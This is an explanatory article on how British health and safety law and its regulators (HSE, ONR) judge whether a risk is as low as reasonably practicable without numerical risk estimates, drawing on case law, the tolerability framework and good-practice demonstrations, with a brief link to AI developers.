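# Showing that risk is as low as reasonably practicable without numerical risk estimates

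## The duty to reduce risk and the ways of showing it has been met

In Britain, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires those whose work creates danger to reduce the risk to other people so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty covers a wet staircase in a café as well as a nuclear reactor. Section 2 requires employers to look after the health, safety and welfare of their own staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires them, subject to the same qualification, to run the business in a way that does not expose anyone else to risks to their health or safety.

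Neither section contains a list of precautions. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator, calls this approach "goal-setting", meaning that the Act sets out what duty-holders (the employers, operators or licensees on whom the legal duty falls) must achieve and leaves them to decide how. Some hazardous substances and activities come under specific legal requirements, and a few activities may begin only with HSE's consent. Otherwise, duty-holders are generally free to choose their methods but must justify their choices. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), published by the nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that a regulator that writes design rules takes over part of the responsibility for safety, whereas a goal-setting regulator leaves it with the operator, who must then demonstrate that the risk is low enough.

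SFAIRP stands for the statutory phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and risk specialists prefer ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which describes the level to which regulators expect duty-holders to bring a risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting, and ONR applies the same test to both. Under that test, which goes back to the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a duty-holder may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. Most real decisions lie between these extremes, and HSE offers no formula for them.

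### Who regulates what

HSE enforces the Act across most of British industry, including factories, construction sites, chemical plants and offshore oil platforms. Local authorities cover lower-hazard premises such as shops, offices and hotels. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is responsible for licensed nuclear sites. Its predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, was part of HSE, so the two bodies share much of their thinking. ONR became a stand-alone regulator in April 2014.

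Large onshore chemical sites are subject to further regulations. HSE's guide to the *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* describes a joint "competent authority" made up of a safety regulator and an environmental regulator. The safety regulator is HSE, or ONR for nuclear sites. The environmental regulator is the Environment Agency in England, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency in Scotland and Natural Resources Wales in Wales. Operators must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. The authority interprets this apparently absolute duty using the ALARP principle where people are at risk.

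Inspectors from these bodies can order improvements or stop dangerous work. HSE obtained more than 300 convictions in 2024/25, and courts can impose unlimited fines and up to two years in prison.

### Hazard, risk and the safety case

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk combines the chance of that harm with how bad it would be. Petrol in a tank is a hazard; the risk depends on how likely the petrol is to escape and catch fire, and on who is standing nearby. This definition does not require a number. HSE accepts a likelihood expressed as a probability ("one in a thousand"), a frequency ("1000 cases per year") or a plain word such as "negligible" or "significant".

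Individual risk is the chance, usually per year, that a hazard will kill or injure a person of a given type. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), HSE used hang-gliding to show why the type matters. A national average risk of one in twenty million is meaningless because hardly anyone hang-glides. Among people who did, HSE put the risk of death at about 1 in 670 a year. Regulators therefore work with a hypothetical person. For a nuclear site, ONR might imagine someone who lives on the boundary fence and whose habits expose them to the most radiation.

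Societal risk concerns single events that harm many people at once. In principle it includes evacuation, lost land and political disruption as well as deaths. HSE outlined how one might put a monetary value on each consequence, multiply it by its probability and add up the results, but it did not think anyone could yet do this calculation. Analysts usually use an FN-curve instead, a graph that shows, for each number N, how often they expect an accident to kill N or more people.

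Even a perfect curve would leave out some of what influences regulators' decisions. In 1993 four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay. The historic risk of death from such activities was low, but ministers and HSE introduced a type of licensing normally reserved for explosives or nuclear plant, because the public expected a very high standard of care from firms that take children on adventures. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) cites this as a case where "societal concerns" outweighed both individual risk and cost.

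A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. On COMAH sites it is called a "safety report", and operators of the larger sites must review theirs at least every five years. The ALARP demonstration is the part of the safety case in which the duty-holder argues that no further measure is reasonably practicable.

### Three kinds of risk assessment

Every safety case is based on some assessment of risk, and assessments differ in how far they use numbers. For example, workers filling a petrol tank from a pipeline might overfill it, and the vapour could spread and ignite. The figures below are invented.

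- **Qualitative:** "Overfilling is unlikely, because an independent alarm closes the inlet valve, but a fire could kill several people."
- **Semi-quantitative:** "A fire after overfilling belongs in the band between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, with severity 'several deaths', so it scores 'high' on the site's matrix."
- **Quantified:** "We expect such a fire once in 4,000 years, and it gives a worker in the nearest office a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year."

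The third statement comes from a series of multiplications. Suppose filling runs past the safe level once in ten years, the alarm fails one time in 100, and the vapour ignites one time in four. Then a fire occurs once in 10 × 100 × 4 = 4,000 years. If the worker is in the office a fifth of the time, and a fire would kill an occupant one time in five, the worker's yearly risk of death is 1 in (4,000 × 5 × 5), or 1 in 100,000.

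A full quantified risk assessment (QRA) repeats this for every important way the plant can fail. In the steps HSE set out, analysts collect component failure rates, allow for human error, and calculate how much material each failure would release. They then work out how the release would reach a person at a particular spot in different weather conditions, estimate the dose and the harm, and add up the results over all the failures. The nuclear industry calls its version probabilistic safety analysis.

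All three assessments of the tank might lead its operator to fit the same second shut-off valve, but only the quantified one produces a figure that can be compared with the limits British regulators have published.

### The tolerability framework

The limits originated in the public planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who held the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. HSE recalled that people had until then tended to regard the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts, some of whom openly thought public discussion would only provoke objections. HSE published its response in February 1988 and revised it in 1992, after Michael Barnes QC held an inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point.

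The word "tolerable" was a deliberate choice. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it is, whereas tolerating it means living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it, and continuing to reduce it where possible. From this HSE drew three tests. The first is whether the risk is so great that society must refuse it altogether. The second is whether it is so small that no further precaution is necessary. The third applies to risks in between, which may continue only if the operator has brought them as low as reasonably practicable.

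*Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the scheme from nuclear power to every hazard under the 1974 Act. It shows the three tests as regions of a triangle, with unacceptable risk at the top, tolerable risk in the middle and broadly acceptable risk at the bottom. HSE saw the design as a way to combine three older criteria, each of which goes wrong when regulators use it alone. The first sets the same limit on risk for every person whatever the benefits, which in practice can mean basing decisions on far-fetched worst cases. The second compares the cost of a measure with the harm it prevents, so it sets no upper limit on risk. The third requires state-of-the-art controls everywhere, so furniture makers would have to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. In the triangle, the limit on risk governs the top region, the comparison of costs and benefits dominates lower down,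 and technical standards supplement them throughout.

HSE set the boundaries by looking at risks that people already ran. The limit for workers was a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year, about the highest that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk. For members of the public, who do not choose the risk, HSE set the limit at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary, 1 in a million, is roughly the yearly chance of electrocution at home. Barnes had wanted a public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted that figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 for industry at large.

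The figure for multiple deaths comes from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. After an HSE study led to safety improvements there, HSE estimated the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year. Ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 2001 the same frequency became a general limit for accidents that kill 50 people or more at any single major industrial activity. HSE cautioned that the criterion might not apply to very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

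ONR has its own targets for accidents at nuclear sites, and they are stricter at several points. All figures in this table are chances per year.

| Boundary | Death of a worker | Death of a member of the public | Many deaths in one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE: unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 (50 or more deaths) |
| HSE: broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | – |
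| ONR: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (100 or more deaths) |
| ONR: broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million (100 or more deaths) |

None of the figures in the table is in the statute. HSE calls its criteria "merely guidelines", to be interpreted with common sense. ONR says that no legal duty requires a risk to be tolerable or broadly acceptable, and that the regions are a policy for deciding where to direct its attention. Limits on radiation dose are separate and legally binding. The legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies in all three regions. An operator whose risk falls below 1 in a million can expect less attention from inspectors, but must still take any reasonable step that remains. ONR treats a risk above the upper limit as a strong indication that the operator has not done enough.

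HSE also says that the framework is not guidance for duty-holders, but Burnup and Smith, two risk consultants, report that companies widely use the 2001 document to set the boundaries against which they judge their own calculations. Those boundaries seem unlikely to change for now, because HSE (2025) is reviewing the ALARP guidelines it wrote for inspectors in 2001 but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

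In practice, the upper limits seldom determine the outcome of an assessment. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in the industry group that includes farming, forestry and fishing other than sea fishing, both far below the upper limit for workers. ONR likewise places most nuclear activities in the tolerable region, and the risk to the office worker beside the petrol tank, at 1 in 100,000, would also fall there. Even when a numerical estimate places a risk in that region, the operator must still show that nothing more is reasonably practicable.

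### Numbers in the framework, few in the demonstrations

Many operators make that argument without calculating the risk, and regulators accept it. According to HSE, inspectors settle most cases by comparing the operator's controls with relevant good practice, meaning controls that HSE already recognises as satisfying the law, and they can often settle harder cases by professional judgement. ONR does not always require a quantitative argument either, but it looks for probabilistic analysis where a plant is complex and its hazards are significant. Even for a major chemical site, the safety report must describe possible accidents and "their probability or the conditions under which they might occur", and the "or" allows a description in words. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the three regions to all risks, "whether or not they are quantifiable".

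This position is odd because the regions have boundaries at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and it is not obvious how anyone can place a risk between them, or judge a cost grossly disproportionate to it, without estimating its size. Either the demonstrations without numbers rely on some substitute for an estimate, or regulators are accepting arguments that lack an essential step.

The question applies to artificial intelligence because employers must already manage the risks of the AI they use at work, as HSE (2026) noted at a January board meeting. Nobody has a credible estimate of the probability of catastrophe from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A similar duty on developers could therefore work only if they can soundly demonstrate, without such an estimate, that risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

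## What the courts have made of "reasonably practicable"

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable", so judges have given the phrase its meaning. The gross disproportion test comes from a 1949 judgment about a death in a coal mine.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay with no timber or lining to hold it, according to the encyclopedia article *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The wall contained a hidden "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the rock around it, in this case a fossilised tree.

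Edwards's widow brought a civil claim against the National Coal Board under the Coal Mines Act 1911. Section 49 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, without qualification. Under section 102(8), the owner's only defence was to prove that it had not been reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent the breach. The Board argued that the walls had been strong and firm and had shown no sign of a defect. It also argued that if it had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, which would cost too much.

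The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board. It did not accept that the Board had to choose between supporting every road and supporting none. The Board had to support only the roads that needed it, which meant finding out which ones did. According to CASCAIDr's summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Board's officials "had never applied their minds" to whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support.

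Lord Justice Asquith's account of the test is the part of the case that has lasted. He read "reasonably practicable" as narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to make a "computation" weighing "the quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it. An owner who showed a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, had met the burden of proof. He added that the owner had to make this computation before the accident.

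### Whether a "computation" means arithmetic

Nobody did a calculation in *Edwards*, although Asquith's wording suggests one. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor, point out that Asquith acknowledged having too little evidence about the size of either the risk or the sacrifice, so gross disproportion did not decide the case. The Board lost before that test was reached, because it had made no comparison of any kind. It needed a reason for leaving this road unsupported when it had supported so many others, and a mining engineer could perhaps have given one without using numbers.

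Later judges have not insisted on arithmetic either. In the Court of Appeal in 2009, Lady Justice Smith thought that Asquith's "quantum of risk" must include the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood, but that does not settle how to combine the two. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that some English judges balance the costs and benefits of a precaution, while others imagine what a reasonable person would have done. Those who balance often require the precaution unless its costs are disproportionately greater than its benefits. Gilles concluded that this leaves a good deal of room for different intuitions about fault. "Computation" is therefore best read as deliberate weighing, which may include figures where they are available.

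Asquith's point about timing may matter more to operators. Rushton and Finch (2018) observe in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* that, on a strict reading, only a defence prepared before the accident will help the defendant. An operator who commissions a calculation after an explosion to show that a missing valve would have made little difference would be too late. That reading may be too strict for criminal trials, where the jury decides objectively whether the defendant could reasonably have done more.

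Five years after *Edwards*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, considered the phrase again in *Marshall v Gotham*, a civil case about another fall in a mine. The cause was slickenside, a smooth, polished surface within the rock, according to the law report, *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954). The company had tested the roof by tapping it and had not used props. The Lords found for the company without relying on numbers. Elliott and Appleby note that none of them used the words "gross disproportion", although two referred to Asquith's judgment. Lord Oaksey asked only whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved". Lord Reid thought it enough to say that an owner must take any practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in the circumstances.

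### The accused must prove it

Breach of the 1974 Act is a crime, and in a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove every part of its case beyond reasonable doubt. But under section 40 of the Act, where a duty is limited to what is reasonably practicable, the accused has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

Lawyers disagreed for years about how much the accused had to prove. An "evidential" burden would require only enough evidence to raise the issue, after which the prosecution would have to disprove it. Self-defence works this way, as Green and Moody (2021) explain in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*. A heavier "legal" burden requires the accused to persuade the jury on the balance of probabilities (that is, that it is more likely than not) that nothing more was reasonably practicable.

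Crown Courts disagreed on whether section 40 required defendants to prove that they had done all that was reasonably practicable, until the Court of Appeal decided *R v Davies* in 2002. Mr Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB digger had crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death. The trial judge told the jury that Davies had to prove his defence on the balance of probabilities, and the jury convicted him. On appeal his lawyers argued that this violated the presumption of innocence. The court accepted that section 40 encroached on that presumption. It acknowledged that jurors who were unsure whether Davies could reasonably have done more might still convict him, because the burden of proof was his.

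The court nevertheless held that the burden was justified. Lord Justice Bean (2021) summarised its reasons in a later judgment, *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v*. People who run a business in a regulated field have chosen to do so and must accept its controls. The prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the required standard of safety was not met. The defendant ought to know the facts that support the defence. If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would shift from what the defendant did to what the regulator thought the defendant should have done. In complicated cases, which may also be the most serious, the prosecution might struggle because only the defendant had the relevant expertise.

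The judges in *Davies* also relied on the fact that the defendant did not face prison. Parliament introduced prison sentences in 2008, which removed that reason. The House of Lords nevertheless approved *Davies* later that year in *R v Chargot*, where Lord Hope said the purpose of the legislation still made the burden proportionate.

A care home company and one of its directors challenged the burden of proof again in 2021. A resident had died from burns after two carers bathed her in scalding water, and the prosecution said that the bath's temperature valve was defective and of the wrong type. Defendants faced heavier penalties by then. Green and Moody report that the average fine had risen from £27,000 per conviction in 2014/15 to £110,000, and that about 8% of convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody. Counsel for the company argued that reasonable practicability was part of the offence,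 so the prosecution should have to prove it, and that HSE now had ample powers to investigate. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal and called the trial judge's ruling "unarguably correct".

### What the prosecution must show first

*Chargot* settled what the prosecution must prove before section 40 applies. Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse* recounts that Shaun Riley died on 10 January 2003 while driving a dumper truck for Chargot Limited. Nobody established the precise cause, according to Casemine's case summary, *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*. Investigators found that Riley had not been wearing a seat belt, and that the firms had provided no training and carried out no risk assessments. CMS's *R v Chargot* reports that all three defendants, two companies and a director, received substantial fines.

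The House of Lords rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution should have identified the particular things they did wrong. The Act requires employers to achieve a result, and the prosecution need only prove that they did not. It does not have to prove specific breaches, but it must give the defendants fair notice of the case against them and, as LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008) notes, must do more than assert that a dangerous state of affairs existed. Lord Hope thought that where an employee has been hurt, the injury itself shows that the employer failed to ensure safety. The employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable.

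Lord Hope limited the Act to material risks that "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". If any conceivable danger counted as a risk, employers would almost automatically be guilty. Later argument has mostly been about how far an employer must foresee what might go wrong.

In *Austin Rover* (1989) a contractor's employee died in a fire while cleaning a paint-spraying booth at a car factory, after the contractor's staff had ignored safety instructions. The House of Lords held that the car maker did not have to guard against misuse of its premises that it could not reasonably have foreseen. *R v HTM* (2006) concerned a traffic management company whose employees had not followed the correct procedures. The Court of Appeal allowed the company to bring evidence about whether it could have foreseen what they did. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* explains that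 the company could also argue that it had met its duty by providing safe systems of work, training and instructions. Many lawyers had thought that a 1999 change in the law ruled out this defence.

The Court of Appeal brought these points together in 2011, in joined appeals by Tangerine Confectionery and the waste company Veolia. In the Tangerine case, a machine for making jelly beans had trapped and killed a worker. The court dismissed both appeals, and New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) concluded from the ruling that employers must look beyond the obvious risks. The judges said that what is "reasonably practicable" depends mainly on how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the injury would be, and what the suggested ways of avoiding it would involve. A jury can consider all of these without numerical estimates. The judges did not say whether the disproportion had to be gross.

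The European Commission had meanwhile challenged the phrase itself. It argued that the European Union's 1989 directive on safety at work made employers responsible for everything except unforeseeable or exceptional events, and that "so far as is reasonably practicable" let British employers escape liability too easily. The European Court of Justice dismissed the claim in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007) because the directive did not require absolute liability. If the Commission had won, British employers might have lost the defence, and with it any need for an ALARP demonstration.

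### Baker v Quantum Clothing

The fullest modern discussion of the test comes from a civil case about noise. Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory in Nottinghamshire, where noise of 85 to 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, damaged her hearing between 1971 and 1989. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a code of practice that recommended a limit of 90 decibels. Her employer had kept within the code, but evidence was growing that lower levels also harmed some people.

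The trial judge dismissed her claim. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and held that employers had been in breach of the Act since January 1978. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two. Its official summary, *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), describes the code as clear official guidance on which a reasonable and prudent employer could rely until the late 1980s. The majority held that the statistics underlying the code did not undermine it. They also held that "safe" is relative, and that courts must judge it by the knowledge and standards of the time. With two years allowed for fitting out factories and supplying protection, an average employer was not liable for noise at this level before 1990.

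Two of the companies, Meridian and Pretty Polly, did worse because they knew more. By early 1983 they understood that noise below the limit would damage some workers' hearing, so the court held them potentially liable from 1985. O'Leary complained in *Factory fit* that this punishes employers who investigate and rewards those who do nothing. The complaint has some merit, but ignorance did not help the Coal Board in *Edwards*, because it had no official standard to rely on and had never considered the question. Quantum, by contrast, had a government code to follow.

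The two dissenting judges thought that the code, read with other material available by 1976, should have alerted employers to the danger, and that ear protection would have reduced it "at not inordinate cost". They would have excused an employer only if the measures were grossly disproportionate to the risk. Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment for the majority, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". O'Leary reads the majority as still requiring a disproportion, but not a gross one.

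HSE and ONR continue to apply the stricter test. They can point out that *Baker* was a civil claim under an older Act, and that the Court of Appeal in *Tangerine* relied on it mainly for its treatment of foreseeability. But the same court treated the wording of the two Acts as materially the same, which makes it hard to explain why "reasonably practicable" should demand more in one than in the other. No criminal appeal has resolved the point. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, reports that a government taskforce proposed in November 2025 to settle it by legislation.

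### What has counted as proof

Most of the evidence that mattered in these cases was of a kind any competent manager could gather. In *Edwards* it was what the Board already did on its other roads. In *Baker* it was a published code, and then what particular companies knew and when. HTM could rely on its training and instructions. Expert witnesses also help juries, and counsel for the care home company told the court in 2021 that both sides call them in almost every health and safety prosecution.

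Courts also consider cost, but they give little weight to a bare claim that a precaution would be expensive. The Coal Board argued that supporting every road would be ruinous but could not say what supporting this one would cost.

No court decided any of these cases on a calculated probability of an accident. *Baker* came closest, because the judges had statistics on how noise affects hearing, but the majority preferred the code. Such figures still affected the outcome, because an employer that understood them could no longer use the average employer's ignorance as a defence. If a company calculates a risk and then does nothing about it, the calculation may become the prosecution's strongest evidence.

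Elliott and Appleby propose making the test numerical. An analyst would divide the cost of a safety measure by the number of deaths it would avert, allow for the uncertainty in both, and compare the result with the value the government places on preventing one death. That value was £1.5 million when they wrote. They suggest that failing to take a measure should be a crime only if it would have cost less than about £0.5 million per death averted. They set the criminal threshold lower than the civil one because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

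That argument is hard to reconcile with section 40. The prosecution has to prove the risk beyond reasonable doubt, but the accused has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that no further measure was reasonably practicable. If an employer's figures leave that question evenly balanced, the employer has not proved the defence and the jury should convict. The Act does not require a worse lapse for a crime than for a civil wrong, though Elliott and Appleby may be right that the law should.

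Rushton and Finch advise operators to document why they believe their risks are ALARP, partly because the document could form the basis of a section 40 defence. The document also has to reach the people in charge of the company. Rushton and Finch describe a safety report that went only to the company's safety manager and the control room, and they ask how those in charge could have known what was in it. An operator in that position might struggle to show that its directors had considered the analysis.

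### Where the burden of proof bites

Suppose that HSE prosecutes the operator of the petrol tank for not fitting a second shut-off valve, and that nobody knows how often the first one fails. Section 40 puts the burden of proof on the operator. The prosecution therefore does not have to prove that the second valve was worth its cost, which could be impossible without the failure rate, and the court can convict without a numerical estimate of the risk. The operator can still win, for instance by showing that it followed a code that HSE accepts for tanks of that type, but it cannot win simply by pointing out that nobody can measure the risk.

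Doubt about whether there is a material risk at all helps the defendant, because the prosecution has to prove that there is one. This is seldom difficult after a death, but it could be the hardest part of a case about a hazard that has never hurt anyone and whose existence experts dispute. *Baker* adds to the difficulty, since the majority judged safety by what people generally knew at the time. The reverse burden therefore helps the prosecution most when the danger is familiar and has a known remedy, as with hot baths and reversing vehicles, and least when nobody yet understands the danger.

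Section 40 also applies only in court, since it governs "proceedings for an offence". Lord Justice Bean described inspection, with sanctions to follow, as the primary means of enforcing the Act, and most disagreements between inspectors and operators end long before they reach a jury. Counsel for the care home director pointed out that before issuing a notice of contravention, a formal finding that someone has broken the law, an inspector must be satisfied that reasonably practicable measures were missing. At that stage the regulator has to identify the shortfall, and an inspector who is unsure may let the matter drop.

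Operators of major chemical sites are less able to benefit from an inspector's doubts. Under COMAH they must make their case to the authority without waiting for an accident or a prosecution. Rushton and Finch describe this as asking operators to "get their defence in first". An inspector judges that defence, so how much operators have to prove depends on what the inspector will accept.

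## The regulators' view: good practice first, judgement next

Inspectors first judge an operator's argument against relevant good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), which it still publishes, explains how its inspectors should use good practice. The nuclear equivalent is ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (NS-TAST-GD-005), whose current edition dates from October 2025.

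### What counts as relevant good practice

HSE accepts good practice as satisfying the law only where it suits the case and the duty-holder applies it properly. In ONR's explanation of "relevant good practice", a "practice" can be a piece of equipment (such as a shut-off valve), a training programme, a maintenance schedule, a method of analysis or even a numerical risk target, and "good" means good enough to bring the risk down to ALARP. Best practice, the highest standard anyone achieves, goes beyond what the law requires, and ONR tells inspectors that they should not normally consider it.

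"Relevant" is the hardest of the three to establish. The duty-holder has to check that the practice suits its plant, hazard and legal duty, and to check how much authority the source has. For example, a code for petrol tanks in open country might be a poor guide for a tank beside an office block.

ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight each would probably carry in court:

1. Approved Codes of Practice, which a regulator has formally approved under the Act. If prosecutors prove that a defendant did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the defendant at fault unless it can show that it complied in some other way. A defendant who did follow the code has done enough on the matters it covers.
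2. Guidance published by the regulators themselves.
3. Other written sources, such as guidance from government departments, trade associations and professional institutes, and British or international standards.
4. Unwritten but well-established practice in an industry.

HSE recognises an industry practice as good practice only if it takes account of the risk to individuals and to society, the costs and benefits, and what is technically feasible. The practice must rely as far as possible on removing hazards and on physical controls rather than on procedures and protective clothing. Its scope must be clear enough for an inspector to tell whether a given plant falls within it.

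Good practice also changes. A new device may control a hazard better, or an old one may become cheap enough for everyone to fit. Researchers may find that a substance is more harmful than they thought, or people may stop accepting a risk. ONR therefore expects regular reviews of what counts as good practice.

### Why following it usually meets the duty

HSE may accept good practice as "a sufficient demonstration of part or whole of a risk/sacrifice computation". Asquith described this computation in *Edwards*, and HSE reasons that somebody has already done it. In a passage that Rushton and Finch quote, HSE says good practice comes from discussions with stakeholders that reached "a consensus about what is ALARP". Those discussions weighed the danger against the cost of controls for a whole class of plant. If a particular plant closely resembles the rest of its class, the balance should be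 much the same, and its operator does not need to repeat the exercise.

Regulators use good practice instead of a site-by-site estimate of risk. The people who agreed the practice judged the size of the risk at the time, perhaps roughly and in words. The operator has to prove that the plant matches what the code describes, which an engineer can check by comparing the two.

Regulators have other reasons for preferring this to a fresh calculation. Major accidents are rare, so there is little experience from which to estimate their frequency, and ONR accepts that quantifying such risks precisely can be very difficult. Where an accident could have severe consequences, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. ONR does not use its risk framework for security threats from thieves or saboteurs, because no one can estimate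 the likelihood of an intelligent adversary's planned actions in the way that engineers estimate many equipment failures. Its inspectors judge those threats qualitatively.

Calculated answers can also be unstable. Rushton and Finch point out that a method is flawed if a small change in interest rates can reverse a safety decision. Relying on established good practice also saves effort. In its *Ways of Working* principles for the nuclear industry, the UK government describes applying such practice as the usual way to meet the duty. ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) lists avoiding unnecessary "first-principles analysis" among the benefits.

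The argument is more convincing for approved codes than for unwritten practice. An approved code has been through a formal process in which people could raise costs and risks, whereas unwritten practice may have grown out of habit, with no record that anybody weighed them. HSE's tests for recognising a practice are meant to catch this problem, but an inspector who applies them to a long-standing custom may have to reconstruct a comparison of costs and risks that nobody made.

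### The demonstration step by step

According to Rushton and Finch, the shortest ALARP demonstration consists of two claims, that relevant good practice covers the whole activity and that the operator follows it. This may be all an inspector needs for a simple, familiar hazard. A longer demonstration has four stages.

The operator first sets out which activities and hazards the argument covers and who could be hurt. ONR expects nuclear operators to consider the whole site, in both the short and long term. They must also consider whether a safety measure could itself create a danger, for instance by activating when it should not.

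The operator then compares its existing controls with good practice, item by item, and lists the gaps. Next it closes the gaps, so that a new plant meets the current standard in full and an existing one meets it as far as is reasonably practicable.

In the last stage, the operator considers measures beyond good practice. ONR reduces this stage to two questions: "What more could be done to reduce the risk?" and "Why shouldn't this be done?" The operator therefore needs a list of further measures and a reason for each one it leaves out, and that reason must amount to gross disproportion. ONR calls this test primarily qualitative and wants balanced, properly reasoned arguments supported by evidence, with cost-benefit analysis as an optional addition. How hard an operator must search for further measures depends on the hazard. Rushton and Finch think a search may itself be disproportionate where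 good practice covers everything. HSE expects a search where an accident could harm many people and the plant does not fit entirely within the standard.

The search for measures follows a hierarchy. The best option is to eliminate the hazard, for example by replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn. Failing that, the operator should reduce the hazard, perhaps by storing less of a dangerous chemical. The next options are controls that prevent an accident and measures that mitigate its effects. Among these, ONR prefers engineered protection to instructions for staff, and measures that protect everyone to those that protect one person at a time.

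Rushton and Finch give a practical reason for this order. When several safeguards fail together in a well-designed plant, the usual cause is a management failure, and measures near the top of the hierarchy depend less on management. A chemical that has been removed from the site cannot explode there even if someone skips an inspection, whereas an alarm works only if somebody keeps testing it. They add that the order is a guide to what to consider early and does not determine which measure is best. A team should not reject a modest measure for fear of seeming to admit that it should have done something more ambitious.

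The list of candidate measures can be long, so operators usually sort it before examining any of them closely. They can drop measures that have no prospect of being reasonably practicable, with a brief explanation. Other measures are prima facie reasonable, meaning that a competent operator would adopt them on first inspection. The operator assumes that these are reasonably practicable unless something later shows otherwise, and moves straight to discussing who will fit them and by when. Only the borderline measures need a closer comparison of cost and benefit, which may include numbers.

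This sorting explains much of how regulators manage without calculated risks. Under almost any estimate of likelihood, a cheap valve that prevents a large fire is reasonably practicable and rebuilding a whole plant to prevent a minor injury is not. For a borderline measure, analysts sometimes assume that it would remove the risk completely. If the cost is grossly disproportionate even then, they can rule the measure out. They don't have to estimate how well the measure would work, but they still need some idea of how large the risk is without it.

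### A reactor loop, argued well and badly

One of Rushton and Finch's case studies concerns a reactor loop in which the operator monitors both the oxygen and the fuel. A mixture of fuel and oxygen can burn only within certain limits, so the operator can prevent an explosion either by keeping the mixture too rich in fuel to ignite or by keeping the oxygen below the minimum needed for combustion.

The regulator read the documents, talked to the operator and concluded that safety depended on the fuel level. That would make the fuel monitor vital, so the regulator asked why the operator had not classed it as safety equipment. The operator replied that it relied on low oxygen for safety. The oxygen monitor was therefore the safety-related one, and the fuel monitor only helped run the process.

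That reply contained no probability, but it established what Rushton and Finch call the "basis of safety": the condition that prevents the accident, and therefore the equipment, people and procedures that have to work. An inspector who knows this can check the right instrument against the right standard. A sufficient argument would then go on to the two questions. With invented details, it might read:

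"An explosion in the loop could kill the six people in the control room. We prevent it by keeping oxygen too low for the mixture to burn. Two independent monitors measure the oxygen, each can shut off the supply automatically, and we install and test them to the industry standard. We looked for a process that needs no oxygen, but none makes this product. A third monitor would add little, because the most likely cause of a double failure is a calibration mistake, which would affect all three. Instead, a different technician now calibrates each monitor. Moving the control room would mean closing the plant for a year, so we have strengthened its walls."

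An inspector can test every sentence of this. The last sentence is the weakest because it compares a year's closure with a risk whose size the operator has not stated. The inspector might accept it because of the other safeguards, or might ask for more analysis.

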